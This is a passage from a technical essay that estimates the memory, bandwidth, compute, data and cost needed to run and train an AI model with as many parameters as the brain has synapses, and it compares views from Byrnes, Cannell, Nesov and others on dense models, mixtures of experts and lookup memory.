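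His remaining method uses the speed at which information moves around the brain, but he did not vet any such estimates. AI Impacts based one on how fast computers follow links in a large network. It took the ratio of this speed to arithmetic speed in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain, and got 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, without checking that the brain has a similar ratio.

The table converts these estimates into H100s, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

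| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec's figure scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Pulses through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1 to 100 |
| Speed of communication | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 9 to 340 |
| Retina, artificial networks scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 |
| Emulating pulses | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Emulating electrical activity within cells | 10²² | 10 million |

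Storing the model takes 1,250 chips. The arithmetic needs more chips than that only if running the model takes more than about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 12 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

### Producing one token

A brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the fast memory of 1,250 H100s. If the model uses every parameter for every token, each chip must read its whole share for each token, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The chips can read at the same time, so reading the whole model takes no longer.

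Each token takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and at 8 bits 1,250 of them can do 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to finish the arithmetic for a token in 0.08 milliseconds. They spend more than 99% of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

The model would fit on far fewer B300s, the chips in NVIDIA's GB300 systems.

| | H100 | B300 |
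|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips to hold 100 TB | 1,250 | 348 |
| Time to read the model once | 24 ms | 36 ms |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.08 ms | 0.115 ms |
| Simultaneous tokens at which the two times are equal | about 300 | about 310 |

Reading the model takes longer on the newer chip because its memory capacity has grown more than its bandwidth. The imbalance between reading and arithmetic has hardly changed. NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, has faster memory but the same 288 gigabytes, so the model would still need 348 chips.

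These machines are faster than a conversation requires. A person speaking 160 words a minute produces a little under four tokens per second, while the H100s could produce 42. At the speed of speech, the model would need

- 7.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of arithmetic, less than half of what one H100 can do,
- 380 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the equivalent of 114 H100s,
- 100 terabytes of fast memory, or 1,250 H100s.

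Memory capacity is therefore the binding constraint by a wide margin. An owner willing to accept a slower model could not save money by removing chips, because the remaining chips could not hold all the parameters. Storing parameters in 4 bits would halve the number of chips needed, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, rounding to 4 bits after training reduced the model's capacity for facts by about two-thirds.

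The arithmetic gives a result close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but this is weak support for his figure because both calculations assume about 10¹⁴ connections, each used at most a few times per second.

### Connecting the chips

The reading time of 24 milliseconds assumes that every chip works on every layer of the model. The chips must then exchange results many times per token, which requires very fast links. H100s usually come in servers of eight with such links. If only the chips in one server could share a layer, the model would have to be split into 156 groups of layers, and each token would have to pass through them in turn. It would take

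156 × 24 milliseconds ≈ 3.7 seconds,

about 14 times too slow for speech. The GB300 system links 72 chips. The model would fit into five of these groups, and a token would take about 0.17 seconds, which is fast enough.

Linking more chips together can therefore make a large model usable even if each chip reads its memory no faster. StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, an automatic summary of a talk by the chip designer Reiner Pope, even names the size of these linked groups as the main constraint on model size. The groups are growing from 72 chips to about 500.

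### Sharing the machine

As with SmolLM2, about 300 users can share each reading of the parameters before arithmetic becomes the limit. The machine can therefore serve all of them in the same 24 milliseconds it would take to serve one.

Sharing the machine among many users greatly reduces the cost of each answer. At $3 per hour for each H100, the rate implied by SmolLM2's training cost, 1,250 chips cost $3,750 an hour. A single user would get about 150,000 tokens in that time at 2.5 cents each, so a 500-token answer would cost about $12. If 300 users shared the machine, the same answer would cost about 4 cents. At 700 watts per chip, the machine draws 875 kilowatts, about 44,000 times as much as a brain, but with 300 users that is only about 3 kilowatts each.

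Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, makes this argument in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, using the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s. Reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, almost the same as for a model 60 times larger, because each chip reads its full memory in both cases. The arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time with one user and about 20% with 100 users.

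Erdil concludes that someone running a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a provider with many customers. He assumes that a provider needs 1,000 people online at once to keep its chips busy. If each customer uses the service for 10 minutes a day, that takes

1,000 × (1,440 minutes / 10 minutes) = 144,000 customers.

His thousandfold ratio comes from rounded chip figures and counts operations per byte, but each one-byte parameter takes part in two operations. With the H100 figures above, about 300 people online at once are enough, which corresponds to 43,000 customers. The saving is also about 300-fold. A real provider would need more customers, because demand falls at night. OpenAI had passed the 300-person threshold by July 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI regularly processed more than 4,000 requests together.

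Sharing does not reduce the minimum size of the machine, and it requires extra memory to store a record of each conversation. In the simplest design, a brain-sized model with 200 layers, each about 200,000 numbers wide, would add roughly 82 megabytes to a conversation's record for every token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens would then fill 670 gigabytes, and 300 such conversations would fill 200 terabytes, twice as much as the model itself. Common designs that shrink the record eightfold would reduce that total to 25 terabytes, which would still require about 310 more H100s.

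The full saving from sharing also requires all users to have the same parameters. If each user had a copy of the model that learned from its own experience, as a person does, the copies' parameters would diverge and the chips would have to read each copy separately. Byrnes considers this kind of learning essential for human-level AI, so he cannot count on the full saving. An owner could limit the loss by keeping most parameters shared and letting only a small part change.

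### One gaming card or a thousand chips

The worked example assumes that a machine needs one byte per synapse. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about that assumption, so their hardware estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single RTX 4090, a top gaming card in early 2023, could run an AI that thinks at human speed and is as good at science as von Neumann, about three years after researchers have learned how to build one. He gave 85% for a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 running the AI at a fifth of human speed or better. At the time, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, about 3,600 times the card's speed, though Byrnes notes that the website's test of human-level ability was much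 easier than his own.

The card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just short of the 10¹⁴ that Byrnes considers a generous allowance. It has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second. If a brain's knowledge comes to 10 gigabytes, the card can hold it and read it all 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is plenty, partly because people don't search their whole memory for every thought. He imagines someone who doesn't notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. A brain that checked every memory several times a second would have made the connection without help.

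Cannell thinks compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, and expects a machine to need something like the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. A graphics card is badly suited to such a circuit because it reaches full speed only when it multiplies two large matrices, while a brain uses scattered connections, a few at a time.

Cannell considers two ways to run such a circuit. A programmer could fill the gaps between connections with zeros so that the card can process the connections as full tables. He estimates that this would make the tables ten times larger and, at 100 updates per second, would require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Alternatively, the card could fetch only the synapses in use. That avoids the wasted arithmetic, but at 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and one byte per event, it takes 10¹⁴ bytes per second of bandwidth, which is the bandwidth of 100 cards.

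Those 100 cards could not hold the circuit, however. Together they have 2.4 terabytes of memory, and storing one byte per synapse would take about 4,200 cards. Byrnes reports that Cannell elsewhere put the requirement at about 1,000 chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic. That number is consistent with data-centre chips that have around 100 gigabytes each. Cannell's figure was for training, but running the model would still take at least as much memory for the parameters as the card count suggests.

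| | Byrnes, 2023 | Byrnes, 2024 limit | Cannell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 10 GB | 100 GB | 100,000 GB |
| RTX 4090s to hold it | 1 | 5 | 4,200 |
| Times per second those cards could read all of it | 100 | about 50 | about 40 |

When Byrnes raised his upper limit on human memory to 100 gigabytes, he left his forecast for the gaming card unchanged, saying that he had already allowed for errors of that size. But one card can't hold 100 gigabytes, so his forecast now depends on either the true figure being under 25 gigabytes or the AI keeping part of its knowledge in slower memory and fetching it when needed. The second is plausible if most memories are not in use at any moment.

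Part of the disagreement is about how brain-like the program has to be. Cannell's figures apply if a machine runs a circuit of about the brain's size, synapse by synapse. Byrnes expects programmers to find other ways of doing the same job. For instance, where the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, a computer could give the idea a serial number. He acknowledges that his reasoning about memory may be confused and that an AI may need 10 to 100 terabytes after all.

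Current models fit neither position well. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max would fill the memory of 100 RTX 4090s, a hundred times what Byrnes expects an AI to need and about a fortieth of what Cannell's circuit would take. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's forecast that one gaming card is enough, since the most capable open-weight models in 2026 are far too big for one. Byrnes could answer that his forecast assumes better algorithms than today's, and that language models use much of their memory for facts no scientist needs.

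Better chips might resolve the bandwidth problem, though probably not soon. The number of arithmetic units on a flat chip grows with its area, while the number of connections to external memory grows only with the length of its edge. A chip twice as wide therefore has four times as many arithmetic units but only twice the bandwidth. Cannell expects designers eventually to copy the brain and put memory and arithmetic in the same place. Such chips would read a model's parameters much faster but would still need enough memory to store them all.

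### Disk, ordinary memory and fast memory

AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) concluded that storage was a negligible part of the cost of matching a brain. It assumed that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes and that disk space costs $30 per terabyte, so the storage would cost $300 to $3,000, or at most 7 cents an hour over five years. It estimated that the computing would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, between 70,000 and 20 million times as much as the storage.

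If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one H100 can do the computing for $3 an hour. Disk storage, at 7 cents an hour, costs about a fortieth of that, so the conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

A model cannot run from disk at a useful speed. Reading all the parameters takes one device's capacity divided by its bandwidth, however many devices share them, because the devices read in parallel. A hard disk that holds 20 terabytes and reads 250 megabytes per second takes 22 hours, so the model would produce about one token a day. A server with a terabyte of ordinary memory reads perhaps 500 gigabytes per second, so each token would take two seconds. That is fast enough for work left running overnight, but about eight times too slow for speech.

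The prices below are rough. The price for ordinary memory is from before the recent shortage. Fast memory comes attached to the chip, so its price is that of a whole H100, assumed to be $25,000.

| Where the parameters are | Price per GB | Price of 100 TB | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | $0.03 | $3,000 | 22 hours |
| Ordinary memory | about $3 | $300,000 | 2 seconds |
| Fast memory, bought as H100s | about $310 | $31 million | 24 milliseconds |

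Each step up to faster storage costs about 100 times as much per byte. For fast memory, AI Impacts' conclusion reverses, because a brain's arithmetic needs one $25,000 chip but its storage needs 1,250. Even at Carlsmith's upper figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which takes about 100 chips, storage would cost 12 times as much as arithmetic.

A buyer of 1,250 H100s is arguably paying mostly for arithmetic units that stand idle, so it is better to price the memory separately. For 100 terabytes to cost no more than the one H100 that does the arithmetic, memory would have to cost at most 25 cents per gigabyte. Disk costs far less than that, but ordinary memory cost well over that even before the shortage. Fast memory costs even more. If a chip maker paid $15 per gigabyte for it, 100 terabytes would cost $1.5 million, or 60 times the price of the H100.

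The shortage has moved prices further from that break-even point. Ordinary and fast memory compete for the same factories, and makers have shifted production towards AI. In 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The *‘AI hardware’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website describes this as a switch to memory for AI only. If ordinary memory costs three times as much as it did before the shortage, 100 terabytes costs $900,000. The exact price in 2026 matters little, because the result would change only if the price fell to less than a tenth of its level before the shortage.

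In 2020, Carlsmith listed a chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. At that price, enough chips to reach his central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would have cost about $100,000. One H100 now reaches that speed for about $25,000.

### Simulating the brain itself

Simulations of real neural circuits have run into the same limits. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), which announces a survey of the field, names memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. It adds that simulations on large GPU clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, but with simplified neurons.

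That ranking probably depends on the level of detail. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the arithmetic for emulating only the pulses takes about 1,000 H100s, roughly as many as storing a byte per synapse. Emulating the electrical activity within cells takes 10,000 times more arithmetic. It would also need more memory to track more variables per cell, but arithmetic could become the limit if the memory needed grew by a smaller factor.

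Researchers can sometimes avoid storing synapses. A group at the University of Sussex simulated part of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. At four bytes each, the synaptic strengths alone would have taken 97 gigabytes, about four times the card's memory. The program instead regenerated a neuron's connections each time the neuron fired, then discarded them, as NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes. The simulation took 35% less time than an earlier one on a supercomputer.

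Izhikevich had also regenerated synapses instead of storing them when he ran out of memory. This works only if a short rule can produce the connections. No such rule can produce the strengths that a brain has learned from experience, so a program using this method would have the typical wiring of a monkey brain without any individual monkey's memories. A model that needs learned information has to store it, and extra arithmetic can replace only the rest of the storage.

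*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the survey's summary, names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to copying an actual brain, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers at the University of Warwick, in *How close are we to building a digital copy*, similarly stress the limits on how much of a living brain anyone can measure. Mapping connections cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the survey projects that this will fall towards $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a whole human brain would still cost nearly $100 billion, about 3,000 times as much as enough H100s to hold one byte for each of its synapses.

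## Training a brain-sized model: compute, data and money

The H100s needed to hold a brain-sized model could also run it at conversational speed. Training it by current methods would take over 2,000 times the computation of the largest training run with a published estimate, and more usable text than seems to exist. But people learn from a tiny fraction of that text. If a brain-sized model could do the same, training it would cost no more than companies already spend on large models.

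### Why the cost grows with the square of the size

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that model size should grow faster than data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that training tokens should double whenever model size doubles, a rule Boaz Barak quotes in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. The best ratio in the DeepMind experiments was about 20 tokens per parameter.

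The rule follows from how errors shrink. Adding parameters reduces one part of a model's error, and adding tokens reduces another part at a similar rate. A budget does the most good when a little more spending on either would help equally, which means that both have to grow together. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute becomes

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120 × *N*².

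A model with ten times the parameters therefore takes 100 times the compute to train. According to Barak, one of the main challenges in scaling AI is finding a way to make training compute grow more nearly in proportion to model size.

Later work has raised the ratio. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about trends in AI hardware, notes that Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. He suspects that the ratio will keep rising, because larger datasets contain poorer text. Compared with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, mixtures of experts need about three times as many tokens per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as many when one in 32 is.

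These ratios give the best model for a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. SmolLM2, for example, was trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter.

### From $1.5 billion to trillions

The forum participant who proposed spending 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 cost started from a price of $450,000 and arrived at about $1.5 billion. That calculation scales up the parameters but not the text. If the tokens also increase 3,000-fold, the cost is

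3,000 × 3,000 × $450,000 ≈ $4 trillion.

Even this figure is too low by Hoffmann's rule, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Raising the ratio to 20 would multiply the cost by almost 12, to nearly $50 trillion.

The starting price is about right for repeating GPT-3's training on newer chips. The training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 221,000 hours on an H100 at 40% of peak speed. That would cost about $440,000 at $2 per hour or $660,000 at $3. OpenAI had to use older chips, and Barak reports estimates of $5 million to $20 million for the original training. His calculation uses the $5 million estimate and rounds GPT-3 down to 100 billion parameters. A model with 100 trillion parameters would then be 1,000 times larger and cost a million times as much, or $5 trillion. He thinks a system that costs more than $100 billion to train might never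 get built, and notes that the Large Hadron Collider cost less than $5 billion.

An estimate based on the hourly price of chips instead of GPT-3's price gives a similar answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. On H100s at $3 per hour each, that would cost about $2.5 trillion. It is also about 2,400 times the compute of the largest published estimate for any training run, which is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

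### Using one parameter in 32

A mixture of experts would be much cheaper to train. Nesov has estimated the cost for a model with 250 trillion parameters, the middle of his range of 200 to 300 trillion synapses for the brain. The model would use one in 32 of its parameters, or about 8 trillion, for each token. He starts with Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per active parameter, then multiplies it by six for sparsity and by 1.5 because the best ratio rises with compute. This gives a ratio of about 350, or 2,700 trillion tokens in total.

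Nesov puts the compute at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the price of the training hardware at $300 billion, assuming chips available in 2029. The usual rule gives somewhat less compute:

6 × (8 × 10¹²) × (2.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

With Nesov's ratios, a sparse model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train and cost around $43 billion on H100s. That is still 40 times the largest published estimate, but less than half of Barak's $100 billion. A dense model of the same size would need nearly 60 times as much compute, even at only 20 tokens per parameter.

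Allen-Zhu and Li found that sparsity reduces storage capacity only slightly. Qwen3.8-Max already uses only one parameter in 25 for each token. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov expects developers to keep increasing total parameters until they reach memory limits, because most of the cost depends on active parameters and on the records of users' conversations.

### More text than people have written

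The dense model's 2,000 trillion tokens are about 1,400 trillion words, or 175,000 words for every person alive. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the value of repeating text. The dense model would need about seven times that stock, and Nesov's sparse model would need nine times, because sparsity reduces the arithmetic but increases the data required.

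Epoch AI expects developers to use up the stock between 2025 and 2030, depending on how much text they give each model beyond the compute-optimal amount. Such estimates can change a lot. In 2022 Epoch AI counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use them all by 2024, but it changed its method after new findings about data quality and training.

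*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for the compute used in pre-training, the main phase of training. At those rates, compute would reach the dense model's requirement in under six years, while text would take more than 60. Compute is unlikely to keep growing that fast, because the cost would reach trillions of dollars, but the comparison suggests that text will run short first.

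Developers can reuse the text they have or generate more from it. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. The essay also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on pairs of similar documents to write one from the other, then used it to generate extra training text. Language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text achieved up to 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that they would have gained from 20 times as much real text. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that generated text could make up most of a much larger dataset. Barak suggests video as another source of training data.

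### Memory for training

Training a model takes far more fast memory than running it, commonly 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its latest correction take two bytes each. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past corrections. For 100 trillion parameters that makes

10¹⁴ × 16 bytes = 1.6 petabytes,

which would fill 20,000 H100s. Companies already have larger clusters than this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought one with 100,000 H100s into service in 2024. Sparsity doesn't reduce this requirement, since training eventually changes every expert, and Nesov's 250 trillion parameters would fill 50,000 H100s.

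Memory is therefore a minor obstacle to training the dense model by Hoffmann's rule, though it is the main obstacle to running the model. The 20,000 chips that could hold the model would take about 4,800 years to do the training arithmetic, and finishing in 100 days would take 350 million chips.

### How little text people need

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, or about 140 million tokens, by the estimate in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Trinity Large trained on 120,000 times as many tokens. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high figure of 105 million words by the age of four, which assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. By either estimate, a child has hundreds of thousands of synapses for every token heard, whereas a model trained by Hoffmann's rule gets 20 tokens for every parameter.

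In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares the computation used in learning with the computation used in working. A person takes 20 years to become a competent engineer, so learning uses about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, put the ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Training the dense brain-sized model would take 50 million times as much computation as running it nonstop for a year at the speed of speech (2.4 × 10²² FLOP), a ratio fairly close to Karnofsky's.

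If a machine could match the brain's ratio, and Byrnes is right that one gaming card can run a human-level AI, the same card could also train one. At human speed, the training would take about 20 years.

One of several explanations for why people need so little text is that they learn from far more than words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a child's sights, sounds and other sensations, if counted as tokens, may match or exceed the training data of a leading model. Byrnes replied that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as capable wherever sight isn't directly needed. This seems a strong objection to treating the quantity of sensory data as the main reason.

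People also bring knowledge to each new task. In a 2018 experiment described in the essay, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. Prior knowledge explains much of why a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but the teenager had to learn most of that knowledge from experience.

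Byrnes argued that a gap remains even with this experience included, because no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing but thought size was part of the problem. He gave a 60% chance that a scaled-up version of an existing method could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. The scaled-up version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computers in current Teslas.

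Others think the brain learns from little data because it is so large. Larger models generally learn more from each token. By Hoffmann's rule, 100 trillion synapses would need about 11 million years of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that early humans died of other causes long before they could make full use of such a brain, so evolution produced one that is very large for the data it gets. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's capacity is too small for the argument to work, and that people's skills level off in a way that doesn't fit it well. He also sees no reason to expect brains to follow the scaling laws of artificial networks, a point he made earlier in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

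### A proposal for very large models and very little text

Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes building a model that is similarly large relative to its training data. It would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, but learn from only about 100 million carefully chosen words. Branwen labels the idea "unlikely".

Branwen starts from grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic, and it soon memorised all the examples but still failed on new ones. After much more training, it began to get the new ones right because it had found a general method. Branwen thinks ordinary training stops at the memorising stage. To get past it, he would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps would move the model away from a solution based on memorising,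 and small steps would let it settle into a better one. He believes this requires an enormous number of parameters, because they provide smoother paths between solutions.

A model trained this way would forget most of its training text but generalise well, much as people do. This would help explain why a brain with so many synapses remembers so little.

The 100 trillion parameter figure is a rough guess. Branwen cites a theoretical paper suggesting that image networks are at least 100 times too small to resist tiny changes made to a picture to mislead them. He thinks a model like GPT-3 might need about 100 trillion parameters for the same reason. He also notes that networks that grok are often hundreds or thousands of times larger than their tasks seem to require.

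He knows of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and warns that early attempts would look like failures because the benefit comes late. He suggests first checking whether the method helps small models with hard arithmetic. He also prefers dense models, because he suspects that sparsity would remove some of the paths between solutions. The savings in Nesov's estimate therefore may not apply to his proposal.

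It would need much less arithmetic anyway. One pass through 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than SmolLM2's training. Even 100 billion tokens, equivalent to 700 such passes, would take only

6 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about an eighth of the largest published estimate. The table compares this with the other two cases, assuming that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $3 per hour.

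| | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Nesov's sparse model | Dense, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 trillion | 250 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Active parameters | 100 trillion | 8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 2,700 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of H100 time | $2.5 trillion | $270 billion | $130 million |
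| H100s to finish in 100 days | 350 million | 38 million | 18,000 |
| H100s to hold the training data for each parameter | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Training on 100 billion tokens requires about the same number of chips for memory as for arithmetic, and any leading AI company could afford the $130 million price. However, the resulting model might be poor.

### Experiments with large models and little data

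Kim and colleagues recently tested the idea on a much smaller scale. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, slightly more than a 12-year-old has heard. The largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio in Hoffmann's rule.

With standard methods, size eventually hurt. The model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text worse than one with 600 million, because it had fitted the training text too closely. Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual amount. After this change, larger models always did better, and their loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, closely followed

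loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*^1.02,

with *N* in billions of parameters. The best loss with standard methods was about 3.75.

The formula is evidence against the view that size alone could make up for a lack of data. It gives a loss of about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, and even an infinitely large model would improve on that by less than 0.04. But the formula is based on only four model sizes, and a brain-sized model would be 70,000 times larger than the largest of them. The experiment also did not test Branwen's repeated changes in learning rate.

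Kim and colleagues did better by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well together as a standard model would with 3.75 times the data. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times, which is still far less than the 120,000-fold difference between a child's words and Trinity Large's training text.

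The extra parameters were needed mainly during training. When eight 300-million-parameter models generated text to train a single new model of the same size, the new model kept 83% of the group's advantage. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that a learner needs spare capacity that it can later do without.

The approach also worked for adding mathematical skill to an existing model with 3 billion parameters. Combining eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, gave an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained by the usual method on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

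Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger reduction in training data. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. The group had 180 parameters per token, compared with 1,000 for a brain-sized model trained on 100 billion tokens. The result is Q Labs' own, and a brain-sized model would have over 5,000 times as many parameters as the group.

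If these methods also cut the data needed for the dense brain-sized model tenfold, the number of different tokens required would fall from 2,000 trillion to 200 trillion, which is within Epoch AI's estimate of the available text. The compute would not fall tenfold, because they go through the text many times and often train several models. Ten passes through 200 trillion tokens take as much arithmetic as one pass through 2,000 trillion, so training would still cost about $2.5 trillion.

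## Holding a large store and reading only part of it

A dense brain-sized model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token because it uses all 100 trillion parameters for every token. If it used only 50 billion of them per token, the arithmetic would fall 2,000-fold, to 10¹¹ FLOP, and doubling the total number of parameters would add almost no arithmetic. The model would need a way to find the right parameters for each token without much computation, and somewhere to store the rest.

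Parameters that are not used for most tokens still improve a model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token, but one had 4.1 billion in total and the other 26.7 billion. The larger model scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.0 for the smaller one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 28.3 compared with 15.2.

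### Sending each token to a few experts

The larger model was a mixture of experts, the most common way to read only part of a store. Mistral Large 4 is one too. In each layer that has experts, a small router multiplies the numbers representing the current token by its own trained parameters to give every expert a score. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The next such layer has its own router, which selects experts again.

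Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts to choose from and uses four of them at each step, plus one that every token shares, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The version Mistral released on 29 October has about 52 billion active parameters, slightly more than the preview had and just under 5% of the total of 1.05 trillion. Since a token uses 4/128 of the selectable experts and all of everything else,

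active parameters = always used + (4/128) × selectable experts,

which puts about 1,030 billion parameters in the selectable experts and 20 billion in the rest of the model. Each token uses about 32 billion of the 1,030 billion.

At one byte each, the active parameters would fit on a single H100, but the whole model needs 14. Experts that one token doesn't use have to stay loaded because, as Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) points out, the model keeps using different ones. If the selections were even and independent, 100 tokens would use 96% of a layer's experts. A router also cannot select experts until the layers before it have finished, which leaves no time to fetch them in advance. The usual link between a server's ordinary memory and an AI chip carries about 64 gigabytes per second. Moving 32 gigabytes of experts across it would take half a second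 per token, about half the speed of speech.

A single user can avoid that transfer by doing the arithmetic on a processor that reads a large, slower memory directly. Spider's Web reports that Mistral Large 4 ran at about 15 tokens per second on an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. That memory delivers roughly 800 gigabytes per second, a quarter of an H100's bandwidth. The smallest compressed version listed in Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* takes up 233 gigabytes. A dense model of that size would have to read all its weights for every token, so it would produce fewer than four tokens per second on the same machine. Sparsity therefore greatly reduced the amount of data read per token. But the official version does not fit on any Mac, and Lautier found no public measurement of how much the compression reduces quality.

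A provider saves much less this way. With 300 users at once, nearly every expert in a layer is used at every step, so the machine reads almost the entire model. Reading it from ordinary memory at 500 gigabytes per second would take about two seconds for each token. Providers therefore keep all the experts in fast memory, and even the 4-bit version, at 610 gigabytes, needs four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips.

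### Searching a table of learned entries

Storing a simple fact, such as a singer's birthday, in an expert wastes compute. To use the fact, the model must multiply by millions of parameters, most of which have nothing to do with it. Lookup memory stores such facts in a large table inside the model, and training adjusts the table's entries along with the other parameters.

In the design that Meta scaled up in 2024, each row of the table has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The model turns the current token into a query, finds the keys most similar to it, and adds a weighted average of only those keys' values to its calculation. The search is the difficult part, because comparing the query with all 67 million keys would take more compute than the rest of a small model.

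*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) had already solved this by splitting keys in half. The model stores two lists of 8,192 half-keys, and any half-key from the first list combines with any from the second to form a full key, giving 8,192² ≈ 67 million full keys. A full key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the best full keys can only come from the best halves. The model therefore finds exactly the same rows with 16,384 short comparisons instead of 67 million long ones. In the paper's tests, a 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast.

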